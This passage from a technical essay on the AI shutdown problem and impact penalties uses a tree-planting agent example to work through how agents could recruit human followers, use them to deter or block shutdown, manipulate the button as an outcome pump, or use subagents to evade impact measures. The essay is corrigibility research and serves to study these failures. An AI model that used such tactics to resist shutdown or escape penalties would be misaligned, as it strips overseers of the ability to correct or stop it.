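| Hire | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Convert | 21 | −6 | 14.25 |
| Convert with an end date | 20.9 | 0 | 15.675 |

The agent now gives up 0.1 hectare to recruit people who will stop when it does, which an agent with utility indifference refuses to do at any level of charge. A charge of just over 0.05 points per hectare is enough to make the agent prefer recruits with an end date. Above 0.5 points, it also prefers hiring people to recruiting them without an end date.

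As with the lottery ticket, the rule fails because the agent treats the button as an "outcome pump", Arbital's term for a device that makes unlikely events happen. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. A strike is a disaster under the normal utility but makes no difference to the shutdown utility. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits. If nobody has pressed the button, the asteroid must have missed, so the part of the score that carries 75% of the weight contains no disaster. The agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. The chance is still 99%, and the agent has only made sure that it will be off when the asteroid arrives.

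The pump gives the tree-planting agent a reason to recruit people whom the charge doesn't cover, such as the campaigners who get the agent shut down after a dry season. Under fixed weights, winning them over scores 0.75 × 19 = 14.25, compared with 0.75 × 16 = 12 for hiring. The charge of a point per hectare never applies to them because they plant nothing. A flat charge for advocates who outlast the agent wouldn't cover them either if they stopped campaigning once they had succeeded.

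Followers can also reduce the charge for their own influence by protecting the agent from shutdown. Suppose the converts in version B have an even chance of staying devoted and planting 12 hectares after a shutdown, or drifting away and planting none, so the average is still 6. If Press is independent of their devotion, Convert scores 14.25 as before. But if devoted followers always talk the programmers out of pressing, the programmers press only when the followers have drifted away, and the expected charge given Press is zero. Convert then scores 15.75, which is more than the end date scores.

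Using the true chance of Press as the weight doesn't obviously help. According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent looks for an action that is best given some chance of Press and that also produces that chance. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit, there may be no such action. An agent that starts from a 10% chance of Press commits to pressing if the asteroid hits. That makes Press 99% likely, and under the new weights it does better to commit to pressing if the asteroid misses. Press is then 1% likely, which makes the first commitment better again, so the agent never settles.

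### Setting the button from outside

Causal indifference avoids the pump, because an agent that imagines someone setting the button from outside learns nothing from its state. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes how to imitate such an intervention with a hidden three-sided die. On one side, which comes up very rarely, an invisible mechanism holds the button up. On another, equally rare, it pushes the button down. Almost always the die shows its third side and the button responds to people in the ordinary way. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its score counts only the two rare cases:

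U = q · [held up] · U_N + (1 − q) · [pushed down] · U_S

Each bracket is 1 if that event happens and 0 otherwise, and q sets the balance between the utilities. In the cases that count, nobody's efforts to press or protect the button make any difference, so the agent has no reason to influence those efforts. Since it can't tell which case it is in, it must prepare for both. Armstrong uses a similar device for the wristband robot, which gets credit only for drinks sold to the 1% of customers whose age a human checks at random.

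Here, a charge on advocates does affect the AI's choice. With equal weights and 1 point per hectare, the two utilities add up to 20 for hiring, 15 for converting and 20.9 for converting with an end date. Devoted followers no longer reduce the charge, because the imagined button press happens whether or not they plead.

The drawback is that the agent plans for strange worlds in which the mechanism holds the button up however hard the programmers push. Taylor points out that the agent will therefore take bad bets. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the programmers will push. Someone asks it for a hectare's worth of saplings and promises four hectares' worth in return if the programmers push the button and it stays up. The agent expects to get back two hectares' worth in the worlds that count towards its normal utility, so it accepts. But in the real world the button works, so the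 agent loses its saplings and gets nothing back.

Taylor raises another problem directly relevant to recruitment, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the shutdown button won't go down when programmers push it, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about what happens in these cases, so it has a reason to manipulate people into leaving it alone when the button fails. Asking the programmers never to use other means would remove that reason, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

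Followers could stop the programmers from cutting the agent's power when the button fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers will push the button, and that if it stays up they cut the power and prevent the second season's planting. Hiring then yields 10 + 5 = 15 hectares in the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up. If the recruits in version B would stand in front of the power station, converting still yields 21, or 20.9 with an end date. After the charge, converting without an end date scores 15, the same as hiring, but converting with one scores 20.9. The charge therefore leads the agent to recruit followers who will disband when the button works, but it doesn't change what they would do if the button failed.

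An imagined press of the shutdown button from outside also gives the agent no information, so the agent can't treat it as evidence that leaving advocates behind does harm, as an ordinary maximiser might. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will by default treat human intervention as interference with no corrective value, though it grants that training for deference could produce the opposite. For such an agent, any reason to avoid leaving advocates behind has to come from the penalty for lasting influence.

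### Obedience, vigilance and caution

It is a separate question whether the people at the button can still use it well. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set three conditions for an agent that its user can safely shut down. They use U for the user's utility, H = 0 for a request to shut down, and S = 0 when the AI and any subagents have shut down.

- Obedience: if the user requests shutdown, it happens. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
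- Vigilance: the user requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be better off if the agent shut down than if it continued.
- Caution: shutting down does no net harm, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is the user's utility if the agent shuts down.

An agent that meets all three is "shutdown instructable", and the paper proves that the user's expected utility is then at least zero. Zero stands for whatever level the user considers acceptable.

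The agent's human followers don't affect obedience, because S covers only the AI and its subagents. But what they do after the shutdown affects the user's utility, so the caution condition takes it into account. Suppose the agent has planted 9 hectares, which the user values at 1 point each, and its converts will plant 6 more after a shutdown, which the user values at −2 points each. Shutting down after Convert is then worth 9 − 12 = −3, and the agent fails the condition. If the user values the converts' hectares at −1 point each, the total is 9 − 6 = 3 and the agent passes. Caution therefore counts the harm done by advocates against the agent, but the agent can offset it with earlier good deeds. The paper acknowledges a similar gap for manipulation in general, where an agent might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

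Caution also prevents an agent from using its followers to deter shutdown. Suppose that letting the agent continue is worth −2 to the user, but shutting it down would start a riot among its followers worth −5. A vigilant user leaves the agent on. The agent would obey a shutdown request, and the user is right not to make one, but only because the agent has made its own shutdown so harmful. Carey and Everitt added caution to stop agents from making themselves indispensable in this way.

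Vigilance protects the user from threats, lies and missing information about the shutdown decision, but it protects less well against conversion to the agent's goals. By the paper's own account, an agent could meet all three conditions and still influence the user's mood or preferences. A programmer who has come to love tree planting may correctly judge that, by her new values, the agent should keep running. She would still count as vigilant, even though she might be the agent's most useful advocate.

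Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance. In one counterexample in the paper, the user wants to shut the agent down half the time. Manipulating the user gives the agent a small gain and may stop the user from asking for shutdown. Agents with utility indifference and agents with causal indifference both manipulate the user. Both would obey a shutdown request, but the user doesn't always make one and ends up with an average utility of −0.25. Hudson suggests that designers could write vigilance and caution into the original goal instead.

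Proposition 16 of *Human Control* states when utility indifference is good enough. The shutdown utility is −k if the AI or a subagent keeps running and 0 otherwise, for some large number k. The agent then meets a slightly weaker version of the three conditions, in which it need only obey requests that could actually arise, provided that:

1. pursuing the normal utility as if no request will come leaves the user vigilant;
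2. an agent that has done so can still obey;
3. whatever the agent does, both a request and no request remain possible;
4. shutting down does no net harm, whatever the agent has done before.

The fourth condition assumes away the problem of harmful converts, because the proposition doesn't apply if they might do more harm after a shutdown than the agent did good before it. If converts do no net harm, the condition holds and the agent is free to leave them behind.

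Proposition 17 sets weaker conditions for causal indifference. The optimal agent must still be cautious and leave the user vigilant, but obedience only has to be possible under some way of acting, because the penalty then leads the agent to act that way. Designers might therefore extend S to people, so that the agent counts as shut down only if no advocate carries on its work. An agent with a large enough k would then choose the end date in version B.

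The problem is that k has to be very large. The proof requires k to exceed twice the best normal score divided by the chance that an action prevents a complete shutdown. If the best score is 21 hectares and a lesson on soil erosion has a 1% chance of turning a student into a lifelong planter, k must exceed 4,200. Giving the lesson would then lower the agent's score by more than 42 points, which is twice the best score it could get from planting trees. If every conversation carries some such risk, only an agent that never speaks to anyone can meet the condition. The paper's own definition of S avoids this result by leaving people out.

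Carey and Everitt also propose a method that maximises the agent's task score while treating the three conditions as hard limits. Applying it directly would require the agent to know the user's true utility. They admit that with this knowledge designers could build an agent to maximise that utility, and instructions would hardly be needed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that being corrigible and being beneficial do not imply each other, so an agent could respond perfectly to its shutdown button and still leave behind a movement that makes people worse off.

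### Two planners with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the agent into two internal planners. One maximises the normal utility, assuming that something outside the world will leave the button unpressed. The other maximises the shutdown utility, assuming that something outside the world will press it. Either planner can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing.

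The shutdown planner is certain the button will be pressed and the normal planner is certain it won't be, so each bets all its later influence on the result. If the button is pressed, the shutdown planner takes over. Otherwise, the normal planner does. Before then, the AI can only take actions that both planners rate at least as highly as the default. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to stop the AI from building machines that resist shutdown, because the shutdown planner would veto them. They are less confident that the AI will never manipulate the button, since bets with outside agents might give it a reason to.

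A penalty for creating advocates also matters when a shutdown planner can veto plans. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 for both planners. In version B, converting scores 21 for the normal planner and −6 for the shutdown planner, which vetoes it. Hiring scores 20 and 0, and converting with an end date scores 20.9 and 0. Converting with an end date is therefore the normal planner's best option among those that are no worse than doing nothing for the shutdown planner. But it is no better for the shutdown planner either, and Wentworth and Lorell note that if the shutdown planner can't do better than the default action, it will be quite willing to veto everything.

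The obvious repair is to give the shutdown planner something to gain, but then the two planners can trade. Suppose the shutdown planner receives 10 points if the AI keeps a full record of its conversations for the programmers. Converting with a record then scores −6 + 10 = 4 for the shutdown planner, which is better than doing nothing. Whether the AI adds an end date depends on how the planners bargain. If their agreement maximises a weighted sum of their scores, the AI leaves out the end date only when the normal planner's weight exceeds about 98%. Wentworth and Lorell do want the normal planner to have most of the bargaining power, so that the AI carries out its task. A commenter on the proposal doubts that designers could set the balance of power, since either planner could threaten to veto everything until it got the share it wanted.

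The two-planner design avoids the outcome pump but shares the other faults of causal indifference, including the bad bets. It also gives the AI no reason to keep the button within people's reach or to look after the people who might press it. Another commenter suggests that both planners might want the button locked in a vault, where nobody could hide it or cut its wires, because both have staked so much on reading it correctly. In that case the AI could have a reason to recruit loyal followers, since they would make good guards.

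The choice of default action creates another problem once the AI has followers. Doing nothing then scores −6 for the shutdown planner, because 6 hectares of planting are already on the way. The planner will therefore no longer veto a new campaign that leaves the total at 6, and it will bargain for plans that drive the existing followers away. Fixing the charge at the moment of Press doesn't prevent this, because nobody has pressed the button yet and the forecast can still change. The easiest way to drive the followers away may again be to spread a rumour about diseased saplings, this time while the agent is still running.

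## Charging for lasting influence through impact penalties

Under utility indifference, the correction term cancels a penalty in the shutdown utility but not one in the normal utility, because the bonus the agent receives after Press already has the normal utility's penalty subtracted. The designers still have to decide what to penalize. Researchers have proposed several impact penalties, which lower an agent's score for changing the world more than its task requires. Some of these would apply to a converted town after the agent's shutdown, and others would not.

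### Setting the price

Suppose the normal utility subtracts λ points for every hectare that the agent's converts would plant if it stopped. In version B, where converts also help while the agent runs, the scores are:

Hire: 20

Convert: 21 − 6λ

Convert with an end date: 20.9

Convert scores lower than accepting the end date once the charge, λ, exceeds 1/60 of a point per hectare, and lower than Hire once λ exceeds 1/6. A charge of 0.02 points per hectare is therefore enough to make the agent accept an end date.

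The penalty has to cover the hectares that the agent's converts would plant if the agent stopped. Penalizing the hectares they actually plant after a shutdown would have no effect, because the penalty is part of the agent's normal utility, which utility indifference counts only in worlds where nobody presses the button.

It takes a higher penalty to deter an agent that values those hectares from converting people. In version A, where converts add nothing while the agent runs, an ordinary maximiser facing a 50% chance of Press scores 17 − 6λ for converting and 15 for hiring, so it hires only if λ exceeds 1/3. The threshold is the same for a neutral agent that counts all hectares and gives both run lengths equal weight.

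A penalty per hectare suits only an agent that plants trees. Another agent might leave behind voters or a religion. Impact penalties are meant to cover such cases without a separate list for each.

### Comparison with a world that never had the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the utility

U = u − μR

where u is a bounded score for the task, R is the size of the agent's impact and μ is its price. They measure impact against a world where the agent never ran. The signal that turns the agent on, X, passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent compares the future it expects given X with the future it expects given ¬X, where the gas blocks the signal.

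One version of R describes each world w by a long list of unrelated variables, V_w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose the agent wins a town's residents over to its goal, and the programmers then switch it off. One variable records whether the residents plant more than 3 hectares over the next few years. The probability that they do is 90% if the agent ran and 10% if it never did. With this variable alone, R is the difference between the two, 0.8. R doesn't depend on who does the planting or whether the agent is still on, so it includes the effect of converting the residents.

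Longer lists weaken the formula because it compares whole lists rather than single variables. Adding ten fair coin tosses to the list spreads the difference of 0.8 over 1,024 combinations, and R drops below 0.001. Summing the differences across all combinations and halving the total would bring R back to 0.8. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of their formula could work.

The measure counts only changes that the agent can predict. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. This counts as low impact because any number of small things could have changed the result. Similarly, a lesson on soil erosion that has a 1% chance of producing a lifelong planter counts as a change in probability of only 0.01. The agent could go on teaching, which the very large shutdown penalty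 in *Human Control* would have prevented.

Another of their measures is how easily someone could tell, perhaps 50 years later, whether the agent had ever run. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace presumably had very little impact. The agent would receive a small penalty for a movement that fades within a year and a large one for a movement that is still planting decades later. Of their measures, this one comes closest to penalizing influence for how long it lasts.

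A general penalty also penalizes the agent for doing its job, since planted hectares are changes too. If R counts every hectare planted, including those the converts would plant after a stop, Hire scores 20 − 20μ and Convert scores 21 − 27μ. Hiring beats converting once μ exceeds 1/7, but above 1 the agent does nothing at all. The range between 1/7 and 1 is comfortably wide, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a workable range will always exist. If designers lower μ gradually, the agent might go from idle to dangerous in a single step, and even the news that an AI had done something could change the world.

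Armstrong and Levinstein get around this problem by exempting the agent's output from the penalty. If the agent sends a message, the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message goes out, whether the agent or a random generator wrote it. For a persuasive agent, this exempts nearly all of its influence. A letter that wins over a town would do so whoever wrote it, so the two worlds match and the agent incurs no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

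They also suggest exempting only an announcement of success. In the tree-planting case, the programmers might announce that the season's target had been met. The penalty would then apply to any movement the agent left behind, unless such movements were also common in worlds where the target was met by luck.

Several low-impact agents could still have a large impact together. A thousand of them might each win one follower and pay almost nothing.

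### Changes the agent could still undo

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight on the penalty. The aim is to set β high enough that the agent will take a slightly longer path to avoid breaking a vase, but low enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette. The end date is like the longer path, since it saves the farmers a lot of trouble and the agent gives up 0.1 hectare.

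Their measure, relative reachability, looks at which states the agent can still get to. Write reach(x; y) for how easily it can get from state x to state y. The value is 1 if it is already there, falls with each step the journey takes, and is 0 if it can never arrive. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

Suppose the world has two states: the town is either converted or not. From the unconverted town, the agent can reach both. If conversion is permanent, the agent loses access to one of the two, so the penalty is 0.5. If the agent could later persuade the town to stop planting, the penalty is zero when reachability ignores travel time, and about 0.2 when reachability shrinks by 10% a step and the reversal would take five steps.

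So the agent gets a smaller penalty if it can undo its influence, even though it loses that ability when somebody switches it off. Krakovna and colleagues do consider futures in which the agent does nothing for a while. But they then measure what it could reach if it started acting again, and an agent that stays off never acts again.

Even when conversions are permanent, each one adds less to the penalty than the one before. Suppose the town has ten residents and the agent can convert each of them permanently. Each conversion halves the number of states still in reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The total penalty for ten converts is only about twice the penalty for one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help. They designed relative reachability to replace a cruder measure that gives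 the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Under that measure, converts after the first would add nothing to the penalty.

### What the agent itself can attain

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_n, which it does not pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the most R_i reward the agent could expect to collect if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

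PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Once the agent's run has ended, it can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward, so every Q_i is zero whether or not the town has been converted. The 6 hectares its converts plant after shutdown therefore add nothing to the penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options".

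AUP does penalise recruiting followers who change the agent's own prospects, but this can favour stubborn followers over obedient ones. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for digging ponds. The agent could dig 10 alone and 6 more with obedient followers, so the penalty for recruiting them is 6/10 = 0.6. Followers who care only about trees would refuse to dig, so the penalty for recruiting them is zero. If λ is 2, obedient converts in version B score 21 − 1.2 = 19.8, which is less than hiring. Stubborn converts still score 21, so the agent recruits the people who are least likely to stop when told.

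The agent does incur a penalty when its followers protect it from shutdown. If there is a 50% chance of shutdown before any digging, the agent expects 5 ponds. If its followers' pleading cuts the chance to 10%, it expects 9, and the penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost every auxiliary goal.

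Their small-scale experiments support this. Agents acted in five grid worlds where the easy route had a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. With 30 randomly chosen auxiliary rewards, AUP agents avoided the side effect in all five. Agents disabled the off-switch under a version of AUP that penalized only losses, and also under relative reachability. This is good evidence that AUP can discourage an agent from protecting itself, but the experiments didn't test whether it discourages recruiting, because none of the five worlds included anyone who could take over the agent's task.

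Turner later suggested replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own goal and penalising only increases in what it can attain after the current step. For an ordinary maximiser that counts all hectares, this penalises acting on the insurance motive. At a 50% chance of Press in version A, the agent expects 5 more hectares after hiring or doing nothing, and 8 after converting. With a penalty of λ points per hectare of increase, converting scores 17 − 3λ, which is below Hire's 15 once λ exceeds 2/3. If the goal stops counting at shutdown, the agent has no insurance motive, but the penalty for by-product advocates also disappears. In version B, the agent would be penalised for the help its converts give while it runs, but not for what they do later.

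### Slow persuasion

The size of an agent's penalty for gradual influence depends on the baseline. Most of these methods compare the agent's effects with some form of inaction, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, but "inaction" can mean several things.

Suppose the agent writes a weekly newspaper column for 50 weeks, and each column persuades one resident to take up planting. Over the same period, ten other residents take up planting for their own reasons, one every five weeks. The agent loses one point per step for each planter of difference between the town and the baseline.

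| Baseline | What the town is compared with | Charge in week 50 | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The town before the first column | 60 | about 1,500 |
| Inaction | The town if the agent had never written | 50 | 1,275 |
| Stepwise inaction | The town if the agent had skipped this week's column | 1 | 50 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for the ten residents who made up their own minds, so it has a reason to talk them out of it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this fault in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

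The inaction baseline penalizes the agent only for its own converts, but it does so again every week. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent once for each convert, when the agent wins them over. That seems fairer, but it can miss slow persuasion. If a column changes a reader's mind only after 30 weeks, the town looks the same the week after the column appears. By the time the reader starts planting, she is part of the baseline, and the agent is never penalized for her.

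Turner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an off-switch. If the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, disabling it now looks almost harmless, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. With their discount rate, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250.

The remedy is to compare what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single point nine steps ahead, which, if a step is a week, would miss the reader who takes 30 weeks to persuade. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step but give distant ones less weight. If the weight falls by 1% a step, the reader's conversion counts for 74% of an immediate one, but if it falls by 10% a step, it counts for only 4%, so penalizing slow persuasion requires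 a discount rate close to zero.

Comparing an action with a pause also fails to penalize effects that would occur even if the agent paused. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if a movement already recruits its own members and would win over the rest of the town anyway, the agent can help it along with little penalty.

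### Talking people out of it again

With an inaction baseline, the penalty continues for as long as the agent's effects last, which gives the agent a reason to undo them. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their simulation, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

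To offset its influence on people, the agent would have to run a second campaign. Suppose it loses 0.05 points a week for each of the 6 hectares its converts would plant, or 0.3 points a week in total. If talking them out of it meant planting 2 fewer hectares itself, the agent would make up the lost points within seven weeks. The farmers might welcome the result, but the agent would be steering people towards whatever they would have believed without it, even when it had taught them something true. It would, for example, try to change the mind of a student who had learned from it why bare hillsides erode.

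Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, because the second campaign is a change compared with doing nothing. But banning all offsetting would go too far, because an end date is an offset arranged in advance, and it is the option the designers want the agent to choose. Turner distinguished offsets arranged in advance from those made afterwards, and was unsure whether a good measure should forbid the first kind.

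Turner also listed requirements for impact measures, though he no longer endorses using the list to grade them. One requirement is that a measure penalise plans that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. His example is juggling bombs, which is low-impact only while the juggler keeps going.

Suppose the tree-planting agent can convert people in version B, use their help, and talk them out of planting at the end of the second step. This reduces the total by 0.3 hectares, so the plan scores 20.7. A penalty on the influence left at the end would be zero, so the agent prefers this plan to hiring. But if somebody presses the button between the two steps, the agent never talks the converts out of planting, and they plant their 6 hectares. Turner's requirement penalizes the influence that would remain if the agent stopped at that point. The plan then scores 20.7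 − 6λ, which is below Hire once λ exceeds about 0.12. The plan with the end date still scores 20.9, because the end date takes effect no matter when the agent stops.

The requirement is especially important under utility indifference, because that agent judges a plan only by how it ends if nobody interrupts it.

### Armstrong's subagents, and people in their place

Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to escape penalties on what it can attain. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It receives a penalty if it becomes better able to reach a red button, which starts 8 moves away. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes closer to the red one, so the robot has to take a 28-move detour.

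The agent can also build a second robot and send it by the short route. The first robot stays at its base, still 8 moves from the red button, and incurs no penalty. Building the second robot is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. But to avoid the penalty, the agent must give up control of the second robot. If the second robot would leave its route to press the red button when told to, the first robot could have the button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would rise.

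Under stepwise inaction, the agent escapes the penalty more completely. It programs its subagent to wait two turns and then pursue the agent's goals. During the wait, the subagent can't affect what the agent could attain, so building it incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which is never penalized, while the subagent works without restrictions.

People fit part of this argument very well. The agent needs a helper that pursues its goal and ignores its other orders. A devoted convert already does both, so the agent doesn't have to build a helper or program it to be independent.

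But the argument also assumes that the agent can precisely control how the subagent would behave in situations that never arise. The agent can't program converts to stay out of its way whenever it might pursue an auxiliary goal. If one auxiliary reward were for clearing farmland, angry tree planters might cut what the agent could clear from 10 hectares to 7, and the agent would be penalized for the difference. A broad set of auxiliary rewards would probably catch some recruitment in this way. But the penalty would be a poor measure of lasting influence, because it depends on how much the converts would obstruct the agent. Armstrong also points out that the agent only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

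An agent can't escape a penalty on changes in the world itself by delegating the work, if the baseline is a world where the agent never acted. The variables in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure change in the same way whether the agent, a robot or a human convert plants the trees, which is the best reason to prefer that kind of measure here.

Designers might instead extend AUP to cover what the agent's helpers can attain. Armstrong objects that the penalty would then have to recognise a subagent, which might be as simple as a boulder rolling in a useful direction. The penalty might also miss human recruits, because recruitment may change what a person chooses to do without changing what she is able to do. For example, a convert who now plants trees for the agent was already able to plant them before she met it.

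One commenter on Armstrong's post asks who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, answers that it depends on his age and many other things, and concludes that a robust measure will need to draw on such details. Another reply calls responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. That may be right for machines, but it is harder to accept for people, because a penalty for everything a former pupil does would treat teaching and manipulation alike.

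### A low-impact layer above the task

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an impact penalty that no gain on the task can outweigh. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight:

1. deference, which rewards waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. low impact
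5. the task

The low-impact score is minus the average change in k auxiliary quantities, each between 0 and 1:

(1/k) Σ |E[u_i | the agent does nothing] − E[u_i | the agent acts]|

The expectations cover the state one step ahead. Nayebi describes this as an extension of AUP, but the u_i are features of the state and need not concern what the agent can attain. The measure could therefore reflect converts if one of the features tracked them. His example features are whether shutdown remains reachable, whether the power supply is preserved and whether the agent's values are unchanged. None of these would change if a town took up tree planting, but his proofs don't require any particular choice of features.

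Suppose designers add a third feature, the share of residents who would keep planting without the agent. A campaign that raises this share from zero to 30% in one step then scores −0.1 for impact. With the right weights, this penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain from its task.

Slow campaigns are harder to handle. A weekly column that raises the share by 0.6 percentage points each week changes the average by only 0.002. Nayebi offers two ways of handling such small impacts. One rounds them up, for example to the next 0.01, which rules out the column and any other conversation with a measurable impact. The other ignores impacts below a margin. With a margin of 0.01, the column incurs no penalty, and after 50 weeks it has persuaded 30% of the town.

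The other layers give some protection. If launching a campaign counts as an action, the agent has to wait for approval, which an overseer can refuse. The truthfulness layer rules out invented flood surveys. Nayebi leaves true but misleading statements to the low-impact layer, which can respond only to the features on its list. He also requires every agent that the first one launches to inherit the same five scores, but that rule can't be applied to a volunteer.

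### Charges based on outside measurements

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but drop the restriction to what the agent can attain. They use scores q_i from any set of outside evaluators, and a designated cautious action a₀ in place of doing nothing:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The agent maximises U(s, a) − λ_t Δ(s, a), where the second term is the impact penalty. One evaluator could estimate how many hectares people would plant if the agent stopped, which AUP does not measure.

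They also adjust the price as the agent works:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the loss observed after an action, α is the loss rate the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the loss is 1 when auditors find that an action has left converts behind and 0 otherwise, with α at 10%, η at 0.05 and a starting penalty of zero. One finding raises the penalty to 0.045, enough to make the agent in version B choose the end date. If the end date isn't available, it takes four findings in a row to raise the penalty to 0.18 and make the agent hire.

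This is a more systematic way to set the penalty than trial and error. But each clean action lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the agent eventually starts converting people again. The method limits only the average rate of losses, so converts accumulate. At a rate of 10%, a hundred actions could leave ten groups of followers. The auditors would also have to judge whether people would carry on without the agent while it was still running, because it can't be penalized after a shutdown.

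*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices side effects as risks under a contract, as an insurer might. An action counts as a side effect if it changes a listed part of the outside world, compared with a default, and the agent alone can't reverse the change freely and at once. This is stricter than relative reachability, because it counts a conversion that would take weeks of argument to undo. The contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator can't choose a more favorable one after seeing the charge.

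The list includes financial ledgers, legal commitments and communications with third parties. A letter to the town would therefore count, but the contract would need another entry to cover what the letter's readers did afterwards.

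## Measuring influence on a person's goals

To penalize an agent for what a letter's readers do afterwards, designers need to measure how much the letter changed them. Total influence is too broad a measure because it includes beneficial changes. A good teacher changes her pupils for life, and a doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking changes him for life too. Children who play in a well-built park may grow up wanting trees on their own street. Penalizing an agent for all such changes would give it a reason to teach badly, because pupils forget bad lessons sooner.

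Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that a system that picks the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't try. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by requesting recommendations that will get them to learn more maths.

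A better measure would distinguish a student who took up forestry after the agent taught him about erosion from a follower who plants trees because of the agent's fake flood survey. It should penalize the agent for influencing the follower, but probably not for influencing the student.

### Shifts in preference

The most fully tested measure comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles a website shows. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before a new recommender was switched on, how it would change its users. They trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen. The model infers users' preferences from their choices, and how those preferences change over time, so it can simulate how the same users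 would behave with a different recommender.

The researchers compared the predicted preferences with two baselines. One was the users' initial preferences. The other was the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences users would develop if the recommender showed them items at random. They then calculated

D = Σ E[value of the chosen item under the new preferences − its value under the baseline preferences]

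with the sum running over time. The shift is large if users love what they get but would have hated it under the baseline preferences.

The researchers penalised such shifts by rewarding a recommender for satisfying users' current, initial and natural preferences at once. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
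|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the penalised recommender was built to maximise it. The more useful finding is that engagement fell by about 30%. The penalty also worked when the recommender was trained on the learned model instead of the true users, with a total of 15.52. But the model's estimate of the total for an unpenalised recommender was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated how harmful the manipulative one was.

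This measure doesn't distinguish the student from the follower. Suppose each now rates a day's planting at 8 out of 10, but would have rated it at 2 if the agent had never spoken to them. The shift is 6 points for both, so the agent receives the same penalty for a sound lesson as for a fake survey.

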